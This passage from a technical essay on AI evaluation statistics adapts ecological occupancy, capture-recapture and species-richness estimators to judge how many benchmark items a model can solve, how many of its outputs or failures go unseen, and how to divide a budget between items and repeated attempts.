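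More attempts would help distinguish between these two models. If the evaluator makes five more attempts at each of the 50 unpassed items, the first model predicts passes on about 8 of them, and the second on 15. A larger benchmark would also distinguish between the two models, but not between the beta distribution and other distributions of p that give exactly the same expected counts.

| Distribution of p | Solvable items | pass@5 | pass@100 |
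|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, with parameters 0.756 and 3.444 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 on 57% of items, 0.30 on 37%, 0.66 on 6% | 100% | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 0 on 25.4%, 0.16 on 57.7%, 0.51 on 16.7%, 1 on 0.2% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With five attempts per item, even a million items would not show whether a quarter of them are unsolvable. Singh and Singh proved this limit for pass@k, and it also applies to ψ. Five more attempts at each of the 50 unpassed items would hardly help here, because all three distributions predict passes on 14 to 15 of them.

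Ecologists met this problem when they tried to count animals by capture–recapture. They trap animals on several occasions, mark them, and use how often each one reappears to estimate how many were never caught. MacKenzie and colleagues relate this to occupancy by comparing the occupied sites to a population of unknown size, and the sites with at least one detection to the animals caught. In an evaluation, the population is the set of solvable items.

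Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that the size of a population is not identifiable without further conditions if some animals are easier to catch than others. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict practically the same data from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples cannot distinguish the models.

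Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, showed that the problem remains even if every animal's detection probability is above some minimum, so ignoring animals that are nearly impossible to catch doesn't avoid it. In the last two rows of the table, for example, every solvable item has p of at least 0.05, but 100 items per hundred are solvable in one row and 75 in the other. An evaluator therefore can't fix the problem by defining "solvable" as having p above 0.05.

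Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini qualified Link's conclusion in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, proving that population size is identifiable within families of distributions that ecologists commonly use. This helps an evaluator who has a good reason to choose a particular family, but the counts may not show which family is right. For example, a beta distribution with no unsolvable items can fit them as well as a mixture of a few fixed values.

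Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that the difficulty comes from using a conditional likelihood, and that using the complete likelihood overcomes it. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that with the complete likelihood, the estimated undetected fraction converges to the sharpest lower bound the data can support, so the true fraction may be larger.

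For the counts in the table of three distributions, the corresponding lower bound on the solvable share is 75%, compared with 60% from the basic occupancy model. The basic model generally underestimates ψ when success probabilities differ, because an item with p = 0.05 looks much the same as an unsolvable one after five attempts, and the model tends to classify it as unsolvable. With a real sample of 100 items, though, 75% is not a safe floor, because the sample is too small to show reliably whether counts in the wider population follow this pattern or the single-p pattern, for which the bound would be 60%.

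### What abundance could mean for a model

Detection probabilities often differ between ponds because some ponds have more toads. Royle and Nichols turned this into a model. If a site has N animals and an observer detects each one independently with probability r, the chance of detecting the species on a visit is

p = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

If r is 0.18, this gives a detection probability of 0.18 for one animal, 0.33 for two and 0.63 for five. A site with N = 0 is unoccupied. Nobody knows N for each site, so the model assumes a distribution for N, such as a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and averages the binomial probability of each detection count over it. With the Poisson distribution, the occupied share is 1 − e^(−λ). The model also estimates abundance, even though the observers recorded only whether they detected the species.

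For the 100 items, λ = 1.10 and r = 0.18 again give 50 items with a pass and 90 passes in total. The expected numbers of items with one to five passes are 23.4, 16.3, 7.6, 2.4 and 0.4. These fall between the two columns of the earlier table. The solvable share is now 67%, and an unpassed item has a 33% chance of being solvable, compared with 20% under the basic model.

In an evaluation, N might be the number of routes to a solution that the AI model can find. If a geometry problem can be solved with coordinates, vectors or a classical construction, N = 3 for a model that can find all three. The analogy is loose because a flock of birds gives an observer several chances of a detection on one visit, whereas a model that tries only one route per attempt gets one chance. If each of two routes leads to a correct answer in 18% of attempts, p is 0.36 rather than 0.33. The routes are also unlikely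 to have the same r.

More importantly, ecologists can in principle count the animals at a site, but nobody has an independent way to count a model's routes. The number N would mainly be a convenient way to let p vary. In his slides *Estimating abundance from occupancy data*, Ridout warns that even in ecology the results may depend on assumptions that are difficult or impossible to verify.

The N-mixture model uses richer data. Royle (2004), in *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, designed it for surveys in which observers count animals on each visit. At one stop on a survey of American redstarts, a small songbird, the ten counts were 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1. The model treats each count as binomial, with the same N at every visit to a site and the same p for every animal:

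count ~ Binomial(N, p), with N ~ Poisson(λ).

The closest parallel in AI evaluation is a task with several things to find, such as a security agent searching many software projects for flaws, several times each. N is the number of flaws the agent can find in a project, and p is its chance of finding each one in a single run. If the agent reports two flaws per run on average, there might be about two flaws it can find in each project and it finds them all every time, or there might be about ten and it finds a fifth of them per run.

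The Poisson assumption lets us tell these apart. Under the model, the correlation between the counts from two runs on the same project equals p, so a correlation of 0.2 implies that p = 0.2 and that the average project has ten flaws within the agent's reach. Such estimates can be imprecise even when all the assumptions hold. In Royle's simulations with 20 sites, five visits, p = 0.25 and an average total of 40 animals, a quarter of the estimates were below 32 and another quarter were above 54.

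Violating the assumptions can cause a larger error. Suppose that p varies from run to run, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, perhaps because some runs start with a better plan. The correlation then falls to 0.13, and an evaluator who used that value as p would estimate 15 flaws per project instead of 10.

*On the robustness of N‐mixture models* (Link, Schofield and colleagues, 2018) examines double counting, changes in population size, and unmodelled variation over time in the detection probability p. They found that small violations of the model's assumptions can cause large biases and that tests of fit are unlikely to reveal them. All three problems could occur in an evaluation, for example if an agent reports the same flaw twice in different words or a provider updates the agent between runs.

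In *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data* (2018), Barker, Schofield and colleagues advise people who need absolute abundance to collect additional data for estimating the detection probability p. For relative abundance, they consider ordinary Poisson regression flexible enough, with measured variables to control for differences in detection. An evaluator comparing two agents on the same projects may need only relative numbers, because the average number of genuine flaws each agent finds per run shows which one finds more.

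Evaluators can also get better data more easily than ecologists. Link and colleagues recommend recapturing marked animals, which takes effort in the field. A flaw in a program has a file and a line number, so an evaluator can record which flaws each run found instead of only how many. Repeated finds then provide direct evidence about p, but some flaws will be easier to find than others, so Link's problem with unequal detection still applies.

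### Welsh and colleagues against the occupancy model

Some ecologists doubt that correcting for missed detections is worthwhile. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, applied the basic model to two species of thornbill, a small Australian bird, in patches of woodland surrounded by pine plantations. Observers visited each patch twice per survey. For the yellow-rumped thornbill, which they seldom detected, the estimated occupancy for some groups of patches swung between 0 and 1 from one survey to another.

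Welsh and colleagues made two main criticisms. First, the equations for the estimates often have several solutions, including some in which every site is occupied, so software may return the wrong one. Second, if detection depends on abundance and abundance varies, the occupancy estimates can be about as biased as if the ecologist had ignored missed detections. Ecologists don't observe abundance directly, so they can't tell how large the bias is. Welsh and colleagues concluded that ignoring missed detections can be better than adjusting for them.

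Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, including MacKenzie, replied in 2014 with a strong answer to the first criticism. In 120 of the 5,000 simulated datasets, the software that Welsh and colleagues used had estimated that no site was occupied even though there were detections, which is impossible for a maximum likelihood estimate. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues repeated the simulations with different software and never got this result. In a check with many starting points, the software's default settings found the best solution on the first try 98.5% of the time. They agree that estimates of exactly 1 occur in small samples, but regard this as a reason to collect more data.

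On the second criticism, they argue that the result of Welsh and colleagues holds only when the variation in detection probabilities is extreme. For some sites, Welsh and colleagues had drawn these probabilities from a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1, which produces many values near zero. One alternative in the reply is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 6. Both distributions have a mean of 1/3, so a simple calculation can isolate the effect of the spread. The table assumes two visits to each of an unlimited number of sites, 40% of which are occupied.

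| Detection probability at occupied sites | Occupancy model's estimate | Share of sites with a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 everywhere | 40% | 22% |
| Beta, with parameters 3 and 6 | 33% | 21% |
| Beta, with parameters 0.5 and 1 | 22% | 19% |

The occupancy model removes most of the error when variation is moderate but little when variation is extreme, even with extra visits. With five visits, its estimate in the bottom row would be 26%, barely above the 25% of sites where observers would have detected the species.

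Both sides therefore accept that unequal detection causes bias, but disagree about how often the bias is severe. AI evaluations may often resemble the bottom row. If the share of unsolved items falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with an exponent below 1, the density of p must rise as p approaches zero, as it does for a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1. With data like these, evaluators can't rely on the basic occupancy model to count most of the solvable items that have no passes.

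Guillera-Arroita and colleagues also object to ignoring missed detections, because an ecologist who does so is estimating the product of occupancy and the chance of at least one detection. If observers report the species at 40% of sites, it could live at 40% and always be detected there, or live at 80% and be missed at half of them. The same objection applies to an evaluator who treats the share of items passed at least once in five attempts as the share that the model can solve. The evaluator can avoid it by calling the figure pass@5, which is well defined whether or not any items are unsolvable.

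### False detections

The basic model treats a single pass as proof that an item is solvable, so one grading error can move an item from one group to the other. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, add a probability f of recording the species on a visit to a site where it is absent. The probability of a particular record with c detections in n visits becomes

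ψp^c(1 − p)^(n − c) + (1 − ψ)f^c(1 − f)^(n − c).

Ignoring f can cause a large error. In simulations with five visits and a true occupancy of 60%, the basic model estimated about 70% when f was 0.05 and about 80% when f was 0.10. The extended model's estimates were close to 60% on average in most cases. More visits make the basic model's error worse, because every unoccupied site eventually gets a false detection.

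Under the extended model, the data don't determine which group of sites is occupied. Suppose that 80% of sites are occupied, with a detection rate of 70% there and 40% at the rest. The model fits equally well if 20% of sites are occupied, with a detection rate of 40% there and 70% at the rest. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that the detection rate is higher at occupied sites (p > f). This seems reasonable for an evaluation too, since a model should pass solvable items more often than the grader wrongly passes unsolvable ones.

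They also applied both models to five bird species at 50 stops on a survey route, with 11 visits to each stop. The extended model fitted much better for three of the species.

| Species | Stops with a detection | Basic model | Extended model | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common yellowthroat | 72% | 72% | 36% | 0.101 |
| Song sparrow | 52% | 52% | 41% | 0.019 |
| Ovenbird | 84% | 84% | 43% | 0.165 |

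These differences don't prove that observers misidentified the birds. Nobody knows the true occupancy, and a group of stops with a 10% detection rate could have very few yellowthroats. The extended model fits two groups with different detection rates, so any strong variation between sites will tend to favour it over a model with a single rate. An evaluator who finds a group of items with a 10% pass rate has the same problem, because the passes may be lucky guesses or grading errors, or the items may be hard ones that the model can occasionally solve.

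Evaluators can check for false passes by reading the attempts that passed, or they can measure f, the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, by running known wrong answers through it. Suppose such a test gives f = 0.02 for the 100 items with five attempts each. Fitting the extended model with f fixed at this value lowers the estimated solvable share, ψ, from 60% to 53%, and implies that four or five of the 50 passed items have only false passes. The drop in ψ is about one standard error of sampling noise.

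### Several species and several models

Ecologists who survey more than one species often want to know whether the species live at the same sites. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a parameter to the occupancy model for the probability that species A and B are both present at a site. In an evaluation, this parameter would be the share of items that two AI models can both solve.

Missed detections make two models look more different than they are. Suppose that both can solve the same 60 of 100 items, with p = 0.30 on each, and that each makes five independent attempts per item. Of the 60 solvable items, we expect both models to pass 41.5, only one to pass 16.8 and neither to pass 1.7. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the models have different strengths and that together they can solve more items than either can alone. A two-species occupancy model accounts for missed detections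 by estimating how often each AI model misses an item that it can solve.

The correction has the same weakness as the single-species model. If the same items are hard for both AI models, their failures on those items will coincide. An item with p = 0.05 for both will usually have no passes from either, and the occupancy model will tend to classify it as one that neither can solve.

The number of parameters also grows quickly with the number of species. Three species require four extra parameters, one for each pair and one for all three together. MacKenzie and colleagues calculate that six species would need 57, and by the same formula ten AI models would need 1,013. Few benchmarks have that many items. Item response models need far fewer parameters, but they assume that items keep roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. When comparing two particular systems, for example to decide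 whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one on some items, the two-species version needs only one extra parameter and doesn't make that assumption.

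## Estimating what a model can do without a fixed list of items

All the methods so far start from a list of items, but some evaluations have no list. An evaluator may ask a model thousands of times to name a theorem, or have an agent search a program for faults, and record the distinct results. The evaluator then wants to estimate how many more distinct results the model could have produced. This differs from using an occupancy model to estimate how many listed items are solvable but unpassed, because the evaluator doesn't know what the missing results are.

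Suppose a model gives 200 answers to the same prompt. The answers contain 60 distinct results, of which 20 appear once and 5 appear twice.

### The chance that the next answer is new

The standard estimate for the probability of an unseen result dates from 1953, when I. J. Good published it. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If f₁ is the number of results seen exactly once in n answers, the estimate is

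unseen probability ≈ f₁/n = 20/200 = 10%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 200 answers and check whether its result appears in the other 199. It is missing only if it appeared once, which is true for 20 of the answers. An answer that follows 199 others is therefore new about 10% of the time.

If a result has probability p of appearing in each answer, the expected number of results seen exactly once in n answers is the sum of np(1 − p)^(n − 1) over all results. Dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the expected unseen probability after n − 1 answers. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite a bound of 2/(n + 1) on the bias from using n − 1 answers instead of n, or about 1 percentage point here. They also used a search algorithm to tailor an estimator to each sample, which reduced the mean squared error to roughly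 80% of the Good-Turing estimator's.

Random error matters more than bias. If results are independent, the standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of results seen twice. This is 2.7 percentage points in the example, so the unseen probability is probably between 5% and 15%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is far weaker. The one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows an error of 36 percentage points either way with 200 answers.

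### A minimum for the number of results

That 10% could belong to ten unseen results or to ten thousand. In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao published an estimate of the smallest number of unseen results that fits the data, based on how many results appeared once and how many appeared twice. If many rare results have already come up twice, few are probably left, but if nearly all of them have come up only once, there must be many that haven't come up at all.

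Let λ = np be the number of times we expect to see a particular result. For a rare result, the chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each over all results gives the expected counts f₀, f₁ and f₂, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that f₁² can't exceed f₀ × 2f₂. Therefore

f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 400/10 = 40.

With the 60 results already seen, this makes at least 100. The two sides are equal only when every result has the same λ. In small samples the formula tends to run high, and it breaks down when f₂ is zero. For that case *CONSIGN* (2025), a paper on image segmentation, gives the bias-corrected version:

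60 + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) = 60 + 380/12 ≈ 92.

The answer depends heavily on a few results. It would be 108 if the number of results seen twice were 3 instead of 5, and 81 if that number were 8.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes another estimate, which divides the number of results seen by their share of the total probability. This gives 60/0.9, or about 67. The method assumes that unseen results are, on average, as common as seen ones, which is hardly ever true, so Chao's figure is more sensible.

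### Why the true number may be far larger

Neither figure comes with an upper limit. In the table, 42 equally common results make up 91% of a model's answers, and rare results make up the other 9%. The last three columns give the expected counts in 200 answers.

| Rare results | Probability of each | Results in all | Distinct results seen | Seen once | Seen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 132 | 57.8 | 17.1 | 6.6 |
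| 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 942 | 59.3 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| 90,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90,042 | 59.5 | 20.3 | 5.1 |

Nobody could tell 942 results from 90,042 with 200 answers, and the bias-corrected Chao estimate would be about 90 for both.

Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, showed the same thing with a real soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species. They constructed communities of ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million species that all fitted the sample, with the rare species making up only 0.5% of each community. Estimates can also rank communities in the wrong order. In a simulated example, Chao's estimator gave one community almost ten times as many species as another, when the second really had twenty times more than the first.

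Haegeman and colleagues recommend diversity measures that give rare species less weight, such as the Simpson diversity, 1/Σp², where Σp² is the chance that two random answers match. If they match 5% of the time, the model's output is as diverse as 20 equally common answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies a related measure to the claims that language models make. These measures are much easier to estimate, but they describe what a model usually produces, and an evaluator interested in capability often cares most about rare outputs.

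### How many theorems language models know

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues tried to estimate how much nine language models know, including what the models had not yet produced. They asked each model for 20 mathematical theorems, 30,000 times, at a temperature of 1. They kept only the theorems they could find on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. Here are seven of the models.

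| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower. Li, Xin and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible because ChatGPT-4o was trained on more data. They also say that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge, although the shares for theorems range from 19% to 84%.

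The totals are forecasts of what each model would produce given 100 times as many further answers. For t times as many, the basic formula for the number of new results is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …,

where f₃ is the number of results seen three times, and so on. *UCS* (2026) notes that this can have high variance once t is moderate or large. At t = 100, a single extra result seen twice would lower the forecast by 10,000. Li, Xin and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version, which multiplies the term in f_s by the chance of at least s successes in k trials, each with probability 1/(t + 1). With k = 8 and t = 100, the first three multipliers of the counts become roughly +7.7, −26 and +52. The forecast is now far more stable, at the cost of some bias.

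To test it, they hid between half and three quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but this tests forecasts only up to t = 3, and the published totals use t = 100. They chose 100 because the estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. Estimates from the smoothed formula stop growing for any data, however many results remain, because the multiplier of f₁ cannot exceed k.

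The choice of k can even determine the estimate. If every result has appeared exactly once, the formula puts the share seen at 15% for k = 6, 12% for k = 8 and 10% for k = 10, whatever the model. In another test, models answered 340 biomedical questions and got credit for the subject keywords attached to each question they answered correctly. The estimated share seen was between 10% and 15% for all nine models. These similar estimates probably reflect the choice of k more than the models themselves.

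A bigger problem with treating the totals as knowledge is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 would then know less than a fifth as many theorems as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is hard to believe. Their totals are more likely low because their answers are less varied. When Li, Xin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a dream job 1,000 times, it gave only 7 distinct answers, which they attribute to more deterministic generation.

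The estimate covers only what the model could produce with a particular prompt and sampling method. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised the estimated totals. Some sampling settings exclude very unlikely words, and extrapolation can't recover the results this rules out. To find out whether DeepSeek-V3 knows a particular theorem, an evaluator would do better to ask about it, although Li, Xin and colleagues point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

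### Estimating the prompts nobody has tried

The same approach can estimate how much better a model might do with a better prompt. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) break prompts into short instructions, such as "no filler words", that repeatably improve a model's performance on a task. They collect these instructions from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts optimised by another program. They treat each instruction as a species, and use the number found once and the number found twice to make a Chao estimate of the total number. They then fit a curve to the value of the instructions found so far and extend it to the estimated total.

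When Spangher and colleagues checked forecasts for prompts with up to eight more instructions, the median error was about 0.02. On four of six benchmarks, extending the curve to infinity changed the score by 0.01 or less. This suggests the search had nearly run out of useful instructions, but it is weaker evidence about prompts in general. The method can't represent changes, such as tone, that don't break down into separate instructions. It also assumes that how easily the search finds an instruction is some guide to its value. A rarely found instruction could still have a very large effect, and an attempt to model such cases directly failed. The researchers say their estimates apply only to the sources they sampled.

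### Issue discovery and its roots in usability testing

Software designers have long asked how many people must try a product to find most of its problems. In 1993, Nielsen and Landauer argued that five are enough, and critics replied that this was far too few. Five users will find most of the problems that each affect 30% of users, but they will miss nearly all of those that each affect only 1%.

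Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, studied this question with AI agents as the users. They gave 32 agents different personas, such as a retired nurse or a physicist, and had each one talk to an AI system about 15 tasks and note any issues. They repeated this for two pairs of models, for 960 conversations in all. After merging similar notes, they found that N agents discovered about 7.8 × N^0.69 distinct issues, so twice as many agents found 61% more issues. A control with 32 identical agents gave an exponent of 0.67, so the steady growth doesn't depend on the personas.

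A power law never levels off, so the curve gives no total number of issues. The curve also depends on how the researchers match results. Changing how similar two notes must be to count as the same issue moved the exponent from 0.47 to 0.90, so doubling the panel would find anywhere from 39% to 87% more issues. Jung and Na also did not verify the issues independently, so some may not be real faults.

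Matching errors especially distort estimates based on rare results, because a result that the evaluator fails to recognise is usually counted as a new one seen once. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) deals with this problem in ecology. In the example of 200 answers, suppose that 5 of the 20 results seen once are misspelt versions of common ones. Correcting them lowers the bias-corrected Chao estimate from 92 to about 73. Wrongly merging different results can make the estimate too low.

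### Overlap between agents

An evaluator can use the simplest form of capture–recapture with two agents. If one agent finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 20 are the same, then the first agent found two thirds of the faults the second found. If it also found two thirds of all the faults, there are 60 in total.

This works only if the agents find faults independently. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on known security flaws, so the true total was known. The leading agents each found about three quarters of the flaws. Three such agents working independently would together miss about 1 in 64, but the top three missed about 1 in 10, and all eight together missed 23 flaws. When agents tend to miss the same flaws, their findings overlap more than independent findings would, and the estimate of the total is too low.

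*Mark-Evaluate* (Mordido and Meinel, 2020) had earlier used capture–recapture for a different purpose, to score machine-written text. It pooled real and machine-written sentences, so the population size was known, and counted a sentence as captured if it was close enough in meaning to others. It scored the machine-written text by how close the resulting estimate came to the true size, because poor text leads to few captures and a bad estimate.

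### Deciding when unseen failures are rare enough

A developer testing an agent before release may only need to know that the next session is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure, not how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability of seeing a new kind, but the ordinary error bars for this estimate assume a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance.

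Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, constructed an upper bound that allows for repeated checks. A simplified version shows the idea. To test whether the unseen probability is below u, start with a score of 1 and after each session multiply it by

1 + u − x,

where x is 1 if the session contained a new kind of failure and 0 if not. While the unseen probability is at least u, the score doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the probability has fallen below u. For u = 0.1, this takes 32 sessions in a row without a new failure, compared with 29 for a test with a fixed size. The full method also averages over different bet sizes and starting points, because early sessions tend to contain many new failures.

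They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. Resampling these sessions let them compare the bound with the true unseen probability, which started at around 15%. The bound held throughout in 97% of trials, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the probability was below 10%.

The guarantee holds only if test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, and it depends on what the developer counts as a new kind of failure. It also gives all failures equal weight, however harmful. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a failure too rare to appear in testing could still do enormous harm, and that no method based on sampling can rule this out.

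## Choosing how many items and attempts to run

An evaluator who can run 500 attempts could try 500 items once each or 50 items ten times each. The first plan estimates the average pass rate over a wide population of items about twice as precisely, but it can be close to useless for answering other questions.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose the evaluator draws J items at random from a large population, makes n attempts at each, and reports the average of c/n. The score would change if the evaluator drew different items, and also if the same attempts came out differently. For an item with success probability p, the variance of c/n is p(1 − p)/n. The values of p themselves vary from item to item, and the two variances add:

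variance of the score = (variance of p + mean of p(1 − p)/n)/J.

Miller (2024) derives this from the law of total variance in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the same result for pass/fail scores. Running more items shrinks both terms, but running more attempts per item shrinks only the second.

If p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5, its mean is 0.25, its variance is 0.0625 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.125. The standard error of the estimated mean is √(0.1875/500), or 0.019, for 500 items run once, and √(0.075/50), or 0.039, for 50 items run ten times. With a fixed total of attempts, the variance of this estimate always rises with the number of attempts per item, n, so one attempt per item is best if extra items cost nothing.

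The table shows how the same 500 attempts serve other purposes. The last column gives the highest p consistent, at 95% confidence, with failing every attempt at an item.

| Design | Standard error of pass@1, items sampled | Standard error of pass@1, items fixed | Standard error of pass@10 | Highest p after no passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 attempt | 0.019 | 0.016 | no unbiased estimate | 0.95 |
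| 250 items, 2 attempts | 0.022 | 0.016 | no unbiased estimate | 0.78 |
| 100 items, 5 attempts | 0.030 | 0.016 | no unbiased estimate | 0.45 |
| 50 items, 10 attempts | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.26 |

If the evaluator wants only the accuracy on the listed items, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, the variance of p doesn't contribute to the error. The error then depends only on the total number of attempts. With 50 items, running each ten times instead of once cuts the error for those items from 0.050 to 0.016. It also cuts the error for the wider population from 0.061 to 0.039, but more attempts at the same 50 items cannot bring it below 0.035.

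Running 50 items ten times each is also the only one of these designs that gives an unbiased estimate of pass@10, or much information about whether the model can solve a particular item. A single failure on an item is consistent with almost any value of p.

Treating ten attempts at each of 50 items as 500 independent results is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.019, which is half the correct value if the items are a sample and somewhat too large if they are fixed. The same problem arises when items come in groups. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. Ten more questions about the same passage therefore add much less information than ten questions about new passages.

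### How much repetition can help

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Each model made five attempts at every problem under each of two prompts. Treating all the attempts as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

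Going from one attempt per item to infinitely many divides the variance of the score by

1 + (mean of p(1 − p))/(variance of p).

For a beta distribution this equals 1 + a + b, or 3 in the example above. Zhou and colleagues found a median of only 1.34, because about 80% of problems had either five passes or none. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the typical model's interval by 14%. However, they ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition may help more at the higher temperatures common in pass@k studies.

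Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness, using an example in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a set of true/false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1. The variance of p triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single attempt at the original temperature. The evaluator therefore gains no precision from the change and can no longer gain any by running more attempts per item.

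Repetition becomes more attractive when new items are expensive. If a new item costs C times as much as an attempt, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

n = √(C × (mean of p(1 − p))/(variance of p)).

In the beta example, ten attempts per item are best when an item costs as much as 50 attempts (C = 50). A budget worth 3,000 attempts then covers 50 items with ten attempts each, for a standard error of 0.039, or 58 items with one attempt each, for a standard error of 0.057. On the LeetCode problems, where repetition helps less, five attempts are best only when a problem costs about 88 times as much as an attempt. The exact number of attempts matters little, because even if a problem cost ten times that much, staying at five attempts would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

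Evaluators need at least two attempts per item to estimate the two variances separately, because with one attempt c is 0 or 1 however p is distributed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs for this reason. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, then deciding whether more would help. In their data, using such pilots on half the problems to predict the limit on the other half gave an average error of 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 using all five runs.

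The balance also shifts when the evaluator compares two models on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same decomposition to the difference between their scores. If the same items are hard for both models, much of the variation between items cancels. Suppose both models' success probabilities follow the beta distribution above, with a correlation of 0.8 between them.

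| Design for each model | Standard error of the difference, separate items | Standard error of the difference, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 attempt | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 50 items, 10 attempts | 0.055 | 0.032 |

More items are still better, but running only 50 now costs much less precision.

Once an evaluator has run every available item, varying the prompt may be a better use of the budget than repeating the same one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The usual strategy, running as many items as possible, stopped reducing the error when the items ran out. Spreading the remaining calls over several versions of the prompt kept reducing it, eventually to half. This assumes that the evaluator wants the average over prompts. If the evaluator cares about one particular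 prompt, the other versions add error.

### More sites or more visits

Ecologists planning a survey have to choose between visiting more sites and visiting each site more often. If they want to estimate ψ, the share of sites where a species lives, one visit per site is the worst possible plan. For the basic occupancy model, with J sites and n visits to each, the variance of the estimate is approximately

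(ψ/J) × [1 − ψ + (1 − P)/(P − np(1 − p)^(n − 1))],

where p is the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site, and P = 1 − (1 − p)^n is the chance of detecting it at least once. With one visit, P equals p, the denominator is zero and the variance is infinite, because a rare species that is easy to detect and a common one that is hard to detect give the same data.

Suppose an AI model can solve 60% of items and passes 30% of its attempts at those. With about 500 attempts in total, the standard error of the estimated share of solvable items is 0.12 for 250 items run twice, 0.066 for 83 items run six times and 0.072 for 50 items run ten times. The table gives the number of attempts per item that minimises the variance of this estimate for a fixed total number of attempts.

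| p on solvable items | 10% solvable | 60% solvable | 90% solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

It is better to spread the visits over more sites when a species is rare, and to visit each site more often when it is common. When a species lives almost everywhere, the choice of sites makes little difference to the estimate, and most of the uncertainty comes from missed detections. The numbers in the first row are large because a hard-to-detect species can be missed on many visits to a site where it lives, so a few visits without a detection are weak evidence that it is absent.

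These calculations assume a large sample and the same p at every occupied site. Benchmark items usually differ in p, so even the best n in the table may be too small to separate hard items from impossible ones, and it is more useful as a minimum than as a target.

### Sending more attempts to the hardest items

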